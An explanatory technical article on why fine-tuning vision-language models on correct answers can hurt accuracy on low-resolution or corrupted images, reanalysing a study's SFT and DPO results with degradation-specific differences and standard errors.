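# Why fine-tuning vision-language models on correct answers alone can fail on degraded images, and how preference training compares

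## Vision-language models, correct-answer fine-tuning and preference training

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, read scanned forms and extract numbers from charts and tables. Developers release them as general-purpose models, and users often fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on data from one task. An easy way to get this data is to run the model on questions with known answers and keep its correct responses for training.

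Fine-tuning a VLM on correct answers alone can make it perform worse on degraded images. In *VisualDeltas*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a VLM this way on clean images. On low-resolution copies, it sometimes scored below the released model they had started from. Preference training, which uses a better and a worse response to the same question, mostly avoided the drop.

Our running example is a 1,120 × 840 pixel image of a table that shows sales by region, with columns grouped by year. The question is how much more the North sold than the South in 2021. The table has 48 for the North and 31 for the South, so the answer is 17.

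### How an image becomes tokens

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. It writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. A VLM adds an image encoder and a connector, which turn an image into vectors of the same kind. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the common design. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. The connector, a much smaller network, converts these vectors into the format the language model takes, often merging neighbouring patches. The resulting vectors are called image tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, the model family that Huang and colleagues used, they sit in the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The language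 model has no other access to the table, so if the encoder's vectors do not distinguish 48 from 43, it can only guess between them.

Models differ in how many image tokens they produce. Many VLMs resize every picture to one fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, which can lose the fine detail needed for reading text (*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). These models produce the same number of tokens for a thumbnail as for a full-page scan. Qwen2-VL and its successors take images at or near their original resolution, so the number of tokens grows with the image's area.

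In Qwen2.5-VL, a patch measures 14 by 14 pixels and the connector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one image token, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the token count as height times width divided by 14 × 14 × 4, which makes 1,024 tokens for an image of 896 by 896 pixels. The resizing code rounds each side to a multiple of 28 before encoding, so the sales table becomes 40 by 30 squares, or 1,200 tokens.

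Huang and colleagues degraded their images by shrinking each side to 10 percent of its original length. This reduces the sales table to 112 by 84 pixels, which is 4 by 3 squares, or 12 tokens. The area falls a hundredfold, so 99 percent of the image tokens are lost. The image also loses detail, because a digit 20 pixels tall shrinks to 2 pixels and each remaining token covers a region that measured 280 by 280 pixels in the original and held many cells.

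The code also enlarges images below a minimum size. In the copy that the Alibaba Wan Team distributes, the default minimum is 3,136 pixels, equal to four tokens. The counts below follow from that code.

| Original image | Image tokens | Each side cut to 10% | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 × 840 | 1,200 | 112 × 84 | 12 |
| 640 × 480 | 391 | 64 × 48 | 4 |
| 320 × 240 | 99 | 32 × 24 (enlarged) | 6 |

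Users can change the limits. The model card for the 7-billion-parameter version, from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives a default range of 4 to 16,384 tokens per image and suggests a range such as 256 to 1,280 to save computation. With that narrower range, the clean table still takes 1,200 tokens, but the code enlarges the shrunken copy to 532 by 392 pixels, so the model receives 266 tokens instead of 12. The digits are no more legible. Anyone who repeats the experiment should record this setting, because it determines whether "10 percent resolution" means few tokens or only a blurry image. Huang and colleagues write that a variable-resolution model can take the shrunken image directly, which suggests few tokens, but they give no image sizes.

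Blur, noise and compression don't change the image's size, so the sales table still takes up 1,200 tokens and loses only detail.

How much the number of tokens matters by itself is hard to tell. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 models from the QwenVL and InternVL families on four high-resolution benchmarks and fitted the share of wrong answers with the formula

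$$L(N,R) = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the size of the language model, *R* the number of image tokens and the other letters fitted constants. (The exponent β here has nothing to do with the beta of preference training below.) The formula tracks their measurements well, with an R² of 0.898, and error falls as *R* grows. But they varied *R* by resizing the images, so tokens and detail rose and fell together. Their smallest images also measured 224 pixels, about twice the width of the shrunken sales table.

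Qwen3-VL keeps the three parts and the two-by-two merging, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its patches measure 16 pixels a side, so an 896-by-896 image gives 784 tokens after merging. Shrinking each side to 10 percent of its length again leaves about one percent of the tokens.

### Correct-answer fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to chosen responses. Write *v* for the image, *x* for the question, *y* for a response, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*, *v*) for the probability of that response under a model with parameters θ. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the average negative log-probability of the chosen responses:

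$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The second form splits the response into tokens, each predicted from the question, the image and the tokens before it. Only text tokens appear as targets. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL in the same way, with image tokens as input and supervision only on the text. The image affects training only by changing the probability of the words.

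In correct-answer fine-tuning (SFT here), every *y* is a response judged correct, and wrong responses are not used. Huang and colleagues obtained these responses by rejection sampling. For the sales table, this means giving the model the clean image and sampling a response, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. The whole response is kept as training data if its final answer matches the answer key, 17, and discarded otherwise.

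The model is then trained on its own responses. No person or stronger model has supplied a better way of reading tables, and SFT makes the model more likely to write what it could already write. If the model later loses accuracy, the cause cannot be another author's style or errors picked up from the data.

The data are still skewed towards questions the model already handled, because a question it never answers correctly contributes nothing. Responses with faulty reasoning can also enter the training set, since only the final answer is checked. For example, if the 2020 columns hold 45 for the North and 28 for the South, a response that uses the wrong year also arrives at 17 and is kept.

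When all the training images are clean, the correct-answer fine-tuning loss doesn't measure how the model performs on degraded ones. The loss also has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point, so how far the model drifts depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps, and how much it has to change to fit the data.

### Preference training and DPO

Preference training uses preference pairs, which are two responses to the same question, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Suppose the model writes "48 minus 31 is 17" when given the clean sales table and "43 minus 31 is 12" when given the shrunken copy. The first can serve as the preferred response and the second as the rejected one.

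The method that Huang and colleagues used is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for text-only models. They start from a standard aim in reinforcement learning: make the expected reward *r* of the responses as high as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With *c* for the whole prompt, the model that best meets this aim has a known form:

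$$\pi^*(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(c,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here *Z*(*c*) makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + β log *Z*(*c*). Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response over another is σ of the difference between their rewards, with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the *Z* terms cancel in the difference. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. For a VLM the prompt includes the image as well as the question. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, restated the loss in this way when they used DPO to reduce hallucinations,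 meaning statements that do not match the image. With *y<sub>w</sub>* for the preferred response and *y<sub>l</sub>* for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,v)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,v)}\right)\right]$$

Some invented numbers show how this affects the pair from the sales table. Each number is the natural logarithm of the probability of a full response, given the clean image.

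| Response | Reference model | Model after some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "48 minus 31 is 17" (preferred) | −12 | −11 | +1 |
| "43 minus 31 is 12" (rejected) | −14 | −17 | −3 |

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), about 0.69. The model already gives the right response about seven times the probability of the wrong one, but this doesn't lower the loss because the DPO loss depends only on the change from the reference model. After some training, the gap between the two changes is 1 − (−3) = 4. With β at 0.1, the loss is then −log σ(0.4), about 0.51.

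The parameter β determines how large a gap is needed to reach a given loss. With β at 0.5, the same gap of 4 already lowers the loss to about 0.13, whereas with β at 0.1 the gap would have to reach 20. A larger β therefore tends to keep the model closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues also show that each pair's effect on the model is weighted, and that pairs the model already separates well count for less. In this example, with β at 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.40. When the researchers removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

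According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), using a reference model implicitly limits how far the trained model drifts from it. This limit is soft because the loss still falls slightly whenever the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers widens, so long training can move the model far from the reference.

The loss also depends only on the gap, so it does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more probable. If the preferred response fell by 1 and the rejected one by 5, the gap would again be 4 and the loss would be the same. SFT can lower its loss on a single example only by raising the probability of the correct response, and it does not use the wrong one.

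Rafailov and colleagues normally run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first and use the resulting model as the reference for DPO. Huang and colleagues skip that stage and use the untuned model as the reference, so in their experiments SFT and DPO are alternative ways to train the same starting model. They do not report β, so it is hard to say how strongly DPO kept the model close to the reference.

### Changes of image quality and changes of dataset

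A distribution shift is any systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Image degradation is a distribution shift in which downsampling, blur, noise or compression makes the image worse, while the question and its correct answer stay the same. If a model fine-tuned on clean images of sales tables does worse on shrunken copies of them, the drop is due to image quality, because nothing else has changed.

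A change of dataset alters more than image degradation does, because it can change what the pictures show, how people phrase the questions, the skills needed and the form of the answer. It can lower scores even on clean images. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model with SFT on photographs, its score on clean mathematics problems fell by 6.51 percentage points, which image quality cannot explain. A test on degraded images from a dataset that the model was not trained on combines both shifts, so we cannot attribute a low score to degradation without knowing the clean score on the same dataset.

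Huang and colleagues used five datasets:

- HiTab asks questions about tables with grouped, hierarchical rows and columns, and often requires several steps of comparison or arithmetic, much like the sales table.
- WikiTableQuestions (WikiTQ) asks for lookups, comparisons and simple totals over tables from Wikipedia.
- VQA v2 pairs ordinary photographs with open-ended questions about objects, attributes, positions and counts.
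- GQA also uses real-world scenes, but its authors generated the questions from structured descriptions of each scene, so that many need a chain of relations between objects.
- MathVision poses mathematics problems that come with a diagram, chart or expression, and depends more on reasoning than on fine visual detail.

The two table datasets come as structured text, which Huang and colleagues rendered as images with their own scripts. They trained on HiTab, VQA v2 and GQA, one at a time, and tested on all five datasets. HiTab has 7,417 training and 1,584 test questions, and they list 8,000 and 2,000 for each of the others. The test count for MathVision looks wrong. The untuned 7-billion-parameter model's score of 24.87 percent would mean 497.4 correct answers out of 2,000, which is not a whole number, while 756 out of 3,040 rounds to 24.87 percent. The paper's other MathVision scores also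 fit a total of 3,040.

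## How to test whether fine-tuning made a model worse on degraded images

A fine-tuned model that scores badly on degraded images may have become worse on clean images too. Finding out whether image quality has anything to do with the loss takes four scores on the same questions: the untuned model and the tuned model, each on clean images and on degraded copies. With *A* for accuracy, the degradation-specific change *D* is

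$$D = \big(A^{\text{degraded}}_{\text{tuned}} - A^{\text{degraded}}_{\text{untuned}}\big) - \big(A^{\text{clean}}_{\text{tuned}} - A^{\text{clean}}_{\text{untuned}}\big)$$

Suppose the untuned model correctly answers 70 percent of questions about clean images like the sales table, and 40 percent about shrunken copies. After fine-tuning, the scores are 64 and 34. Both scores fell by 6 points, so *D* is zero. If the clean score had stayed at 70, *D* would be −6.

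The plain difference on degraded images is the right measure for deciding whether to use the model on poor scans, because a wrong answer does the same harm whatever caused it. *D* is useful for explaining the loss and choosing a remedy. If *D* is near zero, the model has become worse in general, and training it on degraded images may not help.

### Degradations and severities

Tests should use the kinds of degradation expected in actual use. Software that reads faxed invoices needs tests with low resolution and compression, while a phone app needs tests with motion blur and sensor noise. Each degradation needs testing at several severities, because accuracy does not fall in proportion to image quality.

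Huang and colleagues measured this for untuned Qwen2.5-VL models on the 1,584 HiTab test questions, shrinking each side of the image by a different factor. The middle columns below show how the same factors affect the sales table.

| Side length | Sales table: image tokens | Sales table: digit height | HiTab accuracy, 7B model | HiTab accuracy, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,200 | 20 pixels | 67.11% | 58.96% |
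| 80% | 768 | 16 pixels | 67.99% | 60.67% |
| 60% | 432 | 12 pixels | 67.99% | 59.72% |
| 40% | 192 | 8 pixels | 66.60% | 55.81% |
| 20% | 48 | 4 pixels | 56.50% | 44.07% |
| 10% | 12 | 2 pixels | 33.40% | 25.19% |

The 7B model loses almost nothing when images are reduced to 40 percent of their original width and height, which leaves only 16 percent of the pixels. It loses 10 points at 20 percent and another 23 at 10 percent. A test at 40 percent alone would miss these losses, and a test at 10 percent alone would show a large loss but be of little use to someone whose scans come in at half the usual resolution.

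Huang and colleagues write that accuracy at 10 percent approaches random chance. I expect chance to be far lower on open-ended questions about tables, and their own counts are evidence against their claim.

The 7B model answered 529 questions correctly with the tables shrunk to 10 percent, and it had also answered 456 of those correctly at full size. If the two sets of correct answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 355. So the model still reads some of the shrunken tables, or guesses well on the easy questions.

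The small rise at 80 and 60 percent is probably noise. It amounts to 14 questions, and the same untuned model's score differs by 13 questions between two full-size measurements, with 1,063 correct answers here and 1,076 in the main comparison below. Huang and colleagues do not explain the 13-question difference.

For other degradations, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) has the broadest current protocol. It applies 42 kinds of corruption at three severities each, plus seven on-off changes such as flipping the image, for a total of 133 corrupted settings. It tests 11 models on 869 multiple-choice questions sampled from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 sampled from MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions. The question text stays the same, and each image has a fixed random seed, so every model receives the same corrupted picture.

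Their main finding is that how damaged a picture looks is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. On MMBench, glass blur at its lowest severity lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 points, whereas a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6. Compression at its highest severity reduced the Qwen3-VL models' accuracy by only 0.31 points. The upsampling corruption at high severity was the worst setting on MMBench for every model, lowering accuracy by 26 to 34 points.

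Severity still matters within most kinds of corruption. For the Qwen3-VL models, the loss from upsampling grew from 2.3 points at low severity to 13.1 at middle and 28.7 at high. Across all models and corruptions on MMBench, losses of more than 10 points occurred in 2 of 378 cases at low severity, 9 at middle and 38 at high. Glass blur is an exception, since its highest setting did less harm than its lowest. Because "low" blur and "low" noise do different amounts of damage, a tester can put them on a common scale by measuring how many points the untuned model loses at each setting.

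Some of the 133 settings do not fit a test of image quality. Flipping a picture horizontally swaps left and right, which changes the correct answer to some questions but not the answer key. Inverting the colours does the same for questions about colour. The losses of 6.9 and 10.1 points that Saxena and colleagues found for these two changes may partly reflect wrong answer keys.

In models that accept images of any size, shrinking an image to lower its resolution removes both detail and tokens. Enlarging the shrunken sales table to its original size restores its 1,200 tokens but not the detail. Comparing accuracy on the shrunken and enlarged versions shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from having fewer tokens.

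### Which questions to use

Many standard benchmark questions are of little use for testing models on degraded images, because they are either so easy that a model can answer them from a blurred picture or too hard for it at any image quality. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test set called BENCH-C to avoid such questions. They gave 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks to three small models under 19 corruptions at five severities. For each corruption, they measured how much a model's answer varied across the severities. They kept the 1,750 questions on which each of the three models changed its answer under at least one corruption, then narrowed these to 849 by selecting for strong responses and varied subject matter.

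They then tested 13 other models. Averaged over all corruptions, the results break down as follows.

| Clean image | Corrupted image | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.91% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.04% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.82% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.23% |

Accuracy fell by only about 7 points even though nearly 17 percent of the answers changed between right and wrong, because answers that became right offset some of those that became wrong. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean images, 66.7 percent, and the largest drop, 11.5 points.

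Sui and colleagues chose questions that are sensitive to image corruption, so these figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary questions. This is why the researchers describe BENCH-C as a diagnostic tool. It suits a comparison between a tuned and an untuned model because more of its questions can show a difference. Estimating how many users will get wrong answers still requires a representative sample.

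Which models are used to select the questions also matters. Sui and colleagues used three models that were not among the 13 they tested. If a tester instead kept only the questions that the untuned model answers correctly on degraded images, the untuned model would score 100 percent and the tuned model could only tie or lose. Even an unchanged model would seem to get worse on a second run if its answers varied between runs.

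Small samples are another problem. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested two models on blurred images, using 100 questions that both had answered correctly on clean images. Each model got three wrong when the images were blurred, so the comparison rested on at most six questions, and it found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.68). A result like this cannot establish that two models are equally robust.

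### Running the models, with and without images

The tester saves each degraded image once and gives the same files to both models. The prompt, the minimum and maximum image size, the decoding settings and the rule for extracting answers also have to match. Otherwise the tester could mistake a change in answer format for a change in vision. With four degradations at three severities, each model needs 12 runs on degraded images and one on clean images.

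A further test runs the model without images. Saxena and colleagues call the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy without images the visual gain. It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so many of the models' correct answers on MMMU-Pro didn't depend on the picture. Degrading the picture can't lower accuracy much on those questions. The smallest Qwen3-VL model, which had a visual gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, scored slightly better on average with corrupted images than with clean ones.

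The relative corruption error is the accuracy lost to a corruption divided by the visual gain, which is the accuracy gained from seeing the clean image rather than no image. If a model scores 70 percent on clean images, 40 percent on degraded ones and 10 percent with no image, the degradation has removed 30 of the 60 points that the image contributed, so the error is 50 percent. A value above 100 percent means that the model scores lower with the degraded image than with no image.

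The no-image run also helps check whether fine-tuning taught the model which answers are common in a dataset, such as "white" for questions about the colour of plates. Learning these answers raises the model's score at every image quality, and even without an image. If the tuned model gains 5 points both on degraded images and without images, there is little reason to think that it sees better.

### The standard error of the change

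Each question yields four results, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For question *i*, write *t* for the tuned model and *u* for the untuned one:

$$d_i = (t_i^{\text{degraded}} - u_i^{\text{degraded}}) - (t_i^{\text{clean}} - u_i^{\text{clean}})$$

If the untuned model reads the sales table correctly in both versions and the tuned model fails only on the shrunken one, *d* is −1. If the tuned model fails on both, *d* is 0, because the loss is the same with and without degradation. *D* is the average of the *d<sub>i</sub>*. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the *d<sub>i</sub>* divided by the square root of the number of questions, and *D* plus or minus two standard errors gives roughly a 95 percent interval. When several questions share an image, their results are not independent, so the tester should group them by image when estimating the standard error.

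Published papers usually give only the accuracies. The standard error then has to come from treating the scores as independent:

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n}}$$

The formula sums over two scores for a plain difference and four for *D*. The standard error it gives is usually too large, because models tend to get the same questions right or wrong. For the untuned model's fall from 67.11 to 33.40 percent on HiTab, the formula gives 1.67 points, while the question-by-question results give 1.41.

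Estimating *D* to a given precision takes more questions than estimating a plain difference. With accuracies like those on HiTab, the formula gives about 8,700 questions for a standard error of 1 point. Fewer will usually be enough when question-by-question results are used, but with 100 or 200 questions, only very large effects can be detected.

Testing many settings creates false alarms. If a model had not changed at all, about 3 of 133 settings would show a loss at the usual 5 percent level of significance. Choosing one or two main comparisons before looking at the results reduces this risk. The standard error leaves out differences between training runs. Two runs with different random seeds can produce models whose scores differ by more than the sampling error, so a claim about a training method needs several runs.

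### The comparison by Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues compared the untuned 7B model with models tuned by SFT and by two versions of DPO. In the label-free version, the preferred response was always the one given for the clean image. The label-based version used only questions where the clean-image response was correct and the degraded-image response was wrong. Training used only clean images as input. The researchers tuned a model for each combination of the three methods and three training sets, then tested all nine on images at full size and at 10 percent size.

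They report one score for each combination, with no standard errors, and they report no run without images. They tested the tuned models on degraded images only at 10 percent, so it is unknown whether SFT does any harm at 20 or 40 percent.

On clean images, the scores in percent on three of the test sets were:

| Training data | Method | HiTab | WikiTQ | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untuned | 67.93 | 66.40 | 39.95 |
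| HiTab | SFT | 69.89 | 65.90 | 39.05 |
| HiTab | DPO, label-free | 71.91 | 67.15 | 42.05 |
| HiTab | DPO, label-based | 71.40 | 69.90 | 42.90 |
| VQA v2 | SFT | 65.40 | 62.85 | 42.10 |
| VQA v2 | DPO, label-free | 68.81 | 65.40 | 44.60 |
| VQA v2 | DPO, label-based | 70.58 | 68.15 | 44.75 |
| GQA | SFT | 64.27 | 66.05 | 43.05 |
| GQA | DPO, label-free | 70.20 | 68.20 | 43.35 |
| GQA | DPO, label-based | 69.19 | 69.60 | 47.50 |

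SFT improved the model on whichever dataset it was trained on but often lowered its scores on others. Training on VQA v2 raised the VQA v2 score from 60.00 to 65.20 and lowered the MathVision score from 24.87 to 18.36, the largest loss on any dataset. The label-free models scored between 25.16 and 25.66 on MathVision. In the table above, DPO falls below the untuned model only once, on WikiTQ after label-free training on VQA v2.

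The 3B model, by contrast, improved on WikiTQ with every kind of training. Its untuned score was only 38.45 percent, which SFT raised by 7 to 10 points and DPO by 12 to 14. Huang and colleagues don't report scores on degraded images for the tuned 3B models.

At 10 percent resolution, the 7B models scored as follows.

| Training data | Method | HiTab | WikiTQ | VQA v2 | GQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
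| None | Untuned | 33.46 | 40.00 | 50.55 | 33.40 | 23.95 |
| HiTab | SFT | 34.34 | 45.35 | 51.20 | 32.30 | 18.55 |
| HiTab | DPO, label-free | 36.43 | 47.95 | 52.55 | 36.80 | 22.37 |
| HiTab | DPO, label-based | 37.44 | 50.95 | 55.05 | 36.65 | 24.24 |
| VQA v2 | SFT | 29.42 | 43.30 | 55.35 | 34.35 | 16.84 |
| VQA v2 | DPO, label-free | 34.22 | 45.70 | 55.35 | 38.70 | 24.24 |
| VQA v2 | DPO, label-based | 34.09 | 47.55 | 59.10 | 39.35 | 23.85 |
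| GQA | SFT | 31.88 | 45.40 | 54.40 | 36.20 | 15.89 |
| GQA | DPO, label-free | 34.34 | 48.20 | 56.25 | 36.80 | 23.78 |
| GQA | DPO, label-based | 34.72 | 48.20 | 55.60 | 41.15 | 24.18 |

The SFT models score below the untuned model in 6 of 15 cases, all on datasets they were not trained on. The DPO models do so in 3 of 30 cases, all on MathVision and by at most 1.58 points. When trained on the same data, DPO models never score below SFT models, although the two tie once at 55.35.

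Huang and colleagues conclude from these scores that correct-answer training "overfits to high-fidelity visual features". If they are right, the model learns to depend on fine detail that is missing from degraded images.

### Which losses exceed sampling error

The six losses vary considerably in size. The standard errors below use the formula for independent scores, with 3,040 questions for MathVision.

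| SFT training data | Test set, at 10% | Change from untuned | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | GQA | −1.10 | 1.49 | −0.7 |
| HiTab | MathVision | −5.40 | 1.05 | −5.2 |
| VQA v2 | HiTab | −4.04 | 1.65 | −2.5 |
| VQA v2 | MathVision | −7.11 | 1.03 | −6.9 |
| GQA | HiTab | −1.58 | 1.67 | −0.9 |
| GQA | MathVision | −8.06 | 1.02 | −7.9 |

The three losses on MathVision are far too large to be due to the chance selection of test questions, even if the test set had only 2,000 questions, as the paper states.

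The loss of 4.04 points on HiTab is less certain. It passes the usual threshold of about two standard errors, but it is one of 15 comparisons, and a strict correction for that many would raise the threshold to about 2.9. The loss would pass this stricter threshold too if the question-by-question results showed that fine-tuning changed fewer than about 30 percent of the HiTab answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

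The other two losses could easily be noise. The 1.58-point loss would pass even the usual threshold only if fine-tuning changed at most about 10 percent of the answers. For the 1.10-point loss on GQA, the limit is about 6 percent.

So SFT probably left the model worse on degraded images in four of the six cases, at least for these training runs. Three of those four are on MathVision, which is poorly suited to measuring the effect of image quality because shrinking the images to 10 percent lowers the untuned model's score by only 0.92 points, compared with 34.47 on HiTab. The diagrams may remain readable when small, or the model may make little use of them. A run without images would help distinguish these explanations.

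### Subtracting the clean-image changes

The next table compares the change on degraded images with the change on clean ones. It covers HiTab, WikiTQ and GQA for all three SFT models, and also VQA v2 and MathVision for the model trained on VQA v2.

| SFT training data | Test set | Clean change | Degraded change | *D* | Standard error of *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | HiTab | +1.96 | +0.88 | −1.08 | 2.35 |
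| HiTab | WikiTQ | −0.50 | +5.35 | +5.85 | 2.16 |
| HiTab | GQA | −0.90 | −1.10 | −0.20 | 2.14 |
| VQA v2 | HiTab | −2.53 | −4.04 | −1.51 | 2.35 |
| VQA v2 | WikiTQ | −3.55 | +3.30 | +6.85 | 2.17 |
| VQA v2 | VQA v2 | +5.20 | +4.80 | −0.40 | 2.20 |
| VQA v2 | GQA | +2.15 | +0.95 | −1.20 | 2.16 |
| VQA v2 | MathVision | −6.51 | −7.11 | −0.60 | 1.47 |
| GQA | HiTab | −3.66 | −1.58 | +2.08 | 2.37 |
| GQA | WikiTQ | −0.35 | +5.40 | +5.75 | 2.16 |
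| GQA | GQA | +3.10 | +2.80 | −0.30 | 2.17 |

Huang and colleagues use scores from a model trained on VQA v2 as their examples of failure. On degraded HiTab, this model scores 4.04 points below the untuned model, but it also scores 2.53 points lower on clean HiTab. Only 1.51 points are specific to degradation, well within the standard error. On MathVision, it scores 7.11 points lower on degraded images and 6.51 points lower on clean ones, a difference of 0.60. In both examples, most of the loss came with the change of dataset rather than with shrinking the images.

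After SFT on GQA, the model scores 1.58 points below the untuned one on degraded HiTab and 3.66 points below it on clean HiTab. Subtracting the clean change from the degraded change turns the 1.58-point loss into a relative gain of 2.08 points.

Without the same subtraction, we can't attribute the other two MathVision losses (5.40 points after SFT on HiTab and 8.06 after SFT on GQA) to degradation. They are probably also general losses, because the untuned model lost little on the smaller images, and the model trained on VQA v2 lost only 1.52 points when the MathVision images shrank.

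WikiTQ is the clearest evidence against the claim. The model trained on VQA v2 scores 3.55 points below the untuned model on clean tables and 3.30 points above it on degraded ones. All three SFT models have a positive *D* of about 6 points, or 2.7 to 3.2 standard errors. These results are not independent, because they share the same untuned scores. The DPO models also have a positive *D*, from 5.00 to 7.45 points. Nine models trained in different ways all improve by a similar amount, most likely because something lowered the untuned model's scores on degraded WikiTQ tables and fine-tuning of any kind removed it.

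Huang and colleagues instead take the gain on WikiTQ as a sign that their method strengthens the reading of complex layouts, because label-based DPO on HiTab gained 10.95 points on degraded WikiTQ and only 3.50 on clean WikiTQ. But SFT on the same data showed most of the same shift, from −0.50 points on clean WikiTQ to +5.35 on degraded WikiTQ. HiTab also consists of complex tables, and there the gain from label-based DPO was only slightly larger on degraded images (3.98 points) than on clean ones (3.47).

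The fairest test of overfitting to sharp images uses the dataset the model was trained on, because then only image quality differs between training and testing. For SFT, *D* is −1.08 on HiTab, −0.40 on VQA v2 and −0.30 on GQA. The average is −0.59, with a standard error of about 1.3. On all three datasets, the SFT model still beats the untuned model on degraded images.

These results do not rule out a small effect. Outside WikiTQ, seven of the eight values of *D* are negative, and the intervals around them are wide enough to include a loss of several points. Sui and colleagues instead report relative robustness, which is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. On HiTab at 10 percent, the untuned model keeps 49 percent of its clean accuracy and the SFT model trained on VQA v2 keeps 45 percent. The SFT model looks somewhat more fragile on this measure than on *D*, but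 the gap is still only about 1.6 standard errors.

The same subtraction applies to the advantage of preference training. The averages below are in percentage points and cover the nine pairings of three training sets with three test sets (HiTab, WikiTQ and GQA).

| Method | Clean change | Degraded change | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −0.5 | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| DPO, label-free | +2.1 | +4.3 | +2.2 |
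| DPO, label-based | +3.5 | +5.5 | +2.0 |

Label-free DPO leads SFT by 3.0 points on degraded images and 2.6 points on clean ones. Label-based DPO leads SFT by 4.2 points on degraded images and about 4 on clean ones. Without WikiTQ, the average *D* is −0.4 for SFT, −0.1 for label-free DPO and zero for label-based DPO. Preference training produced better models in these experiments on both clean and degraded images, but there is little evidence that it made them more robust to degradation.

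## Why a fine-tuned model can fall below the untuned one

In the eleven comparisons above, whenever SFT lowered the score on degraded images, it also lowered the score on clean images from the same dataset. An explanation therefore has to account for a general decline as well as any extra weakness on degraded images. There are four plausible causes. The model may come to rely on fine detail, it may forget skills or change how it answers, it may learn to state details it cannot see, or fine-tuning may damage its visual information or lead it to use that information badly. Several of these can happen at once, but they affect the scores differently.

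### Reliance on fine detail

Suppose the model is asked whether the region in the top row of the sales table sold more in 2021 than the region in the bottom row. It can use a coarse cue, the row shading, or a fine cue, the digits. The table's designer shaded each row according to its total sales over all years, and the darker row also sold more in 2021 in 80 percent of such tables. The shading is still visible when the table is shrunk. At full size, the model can answer from the digits correctly 95 percent of the time. In a shrunken table the digits are illegible, so an answer based on them is right half the time.

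| Model | Clean images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, follows the shading | 80% | 80% |
| Tuned, follows the digits | 95% | 50% |
| Change | +15 points | −30 points |

The degradation-specific change *D* is −45 points. This cause shows up as a gain on clean images and a loss on degraded ones.

Training on clean images favours the digits because, if the two cues err independently, the digits are right in 83 percent of the cases where the cues disagree. A better model would use the digits when they are legible and the shading otherwise, which would make it right on 95 percent of clean images and 80 percent of degraded ones. But on clean images it would give the same answers as a model that always uses the digits, so training on clean images does not favour it.

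Rejection sampling weakens the shift. A model that always follows the shading is right only when the shading is right, so the responses kept for training all reinforce its use of the shading. Training can favour the digits only if the model already uses them sometimes. Suppose it uses each cue in half of its responses and states which one it used. It would then score 87.5 percent on clean images, and 54 percent of its correct responses would use the digits. If training reproduces that mix, the clean score rises by 0.6 points and the degraded score falls by 1.3. Repeated rounds, or training that overshoots the mix, would have a larger effect.

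In the four of eleven comparisons where SFT raised the score on clean images, it also raised the score on degraded ones. The gain on degraded images was slightly smaller, but the difference could be noise. Reliance on detail is also a poor explanation for the largest losses, which were on MathVision, where image sharpness matters little.

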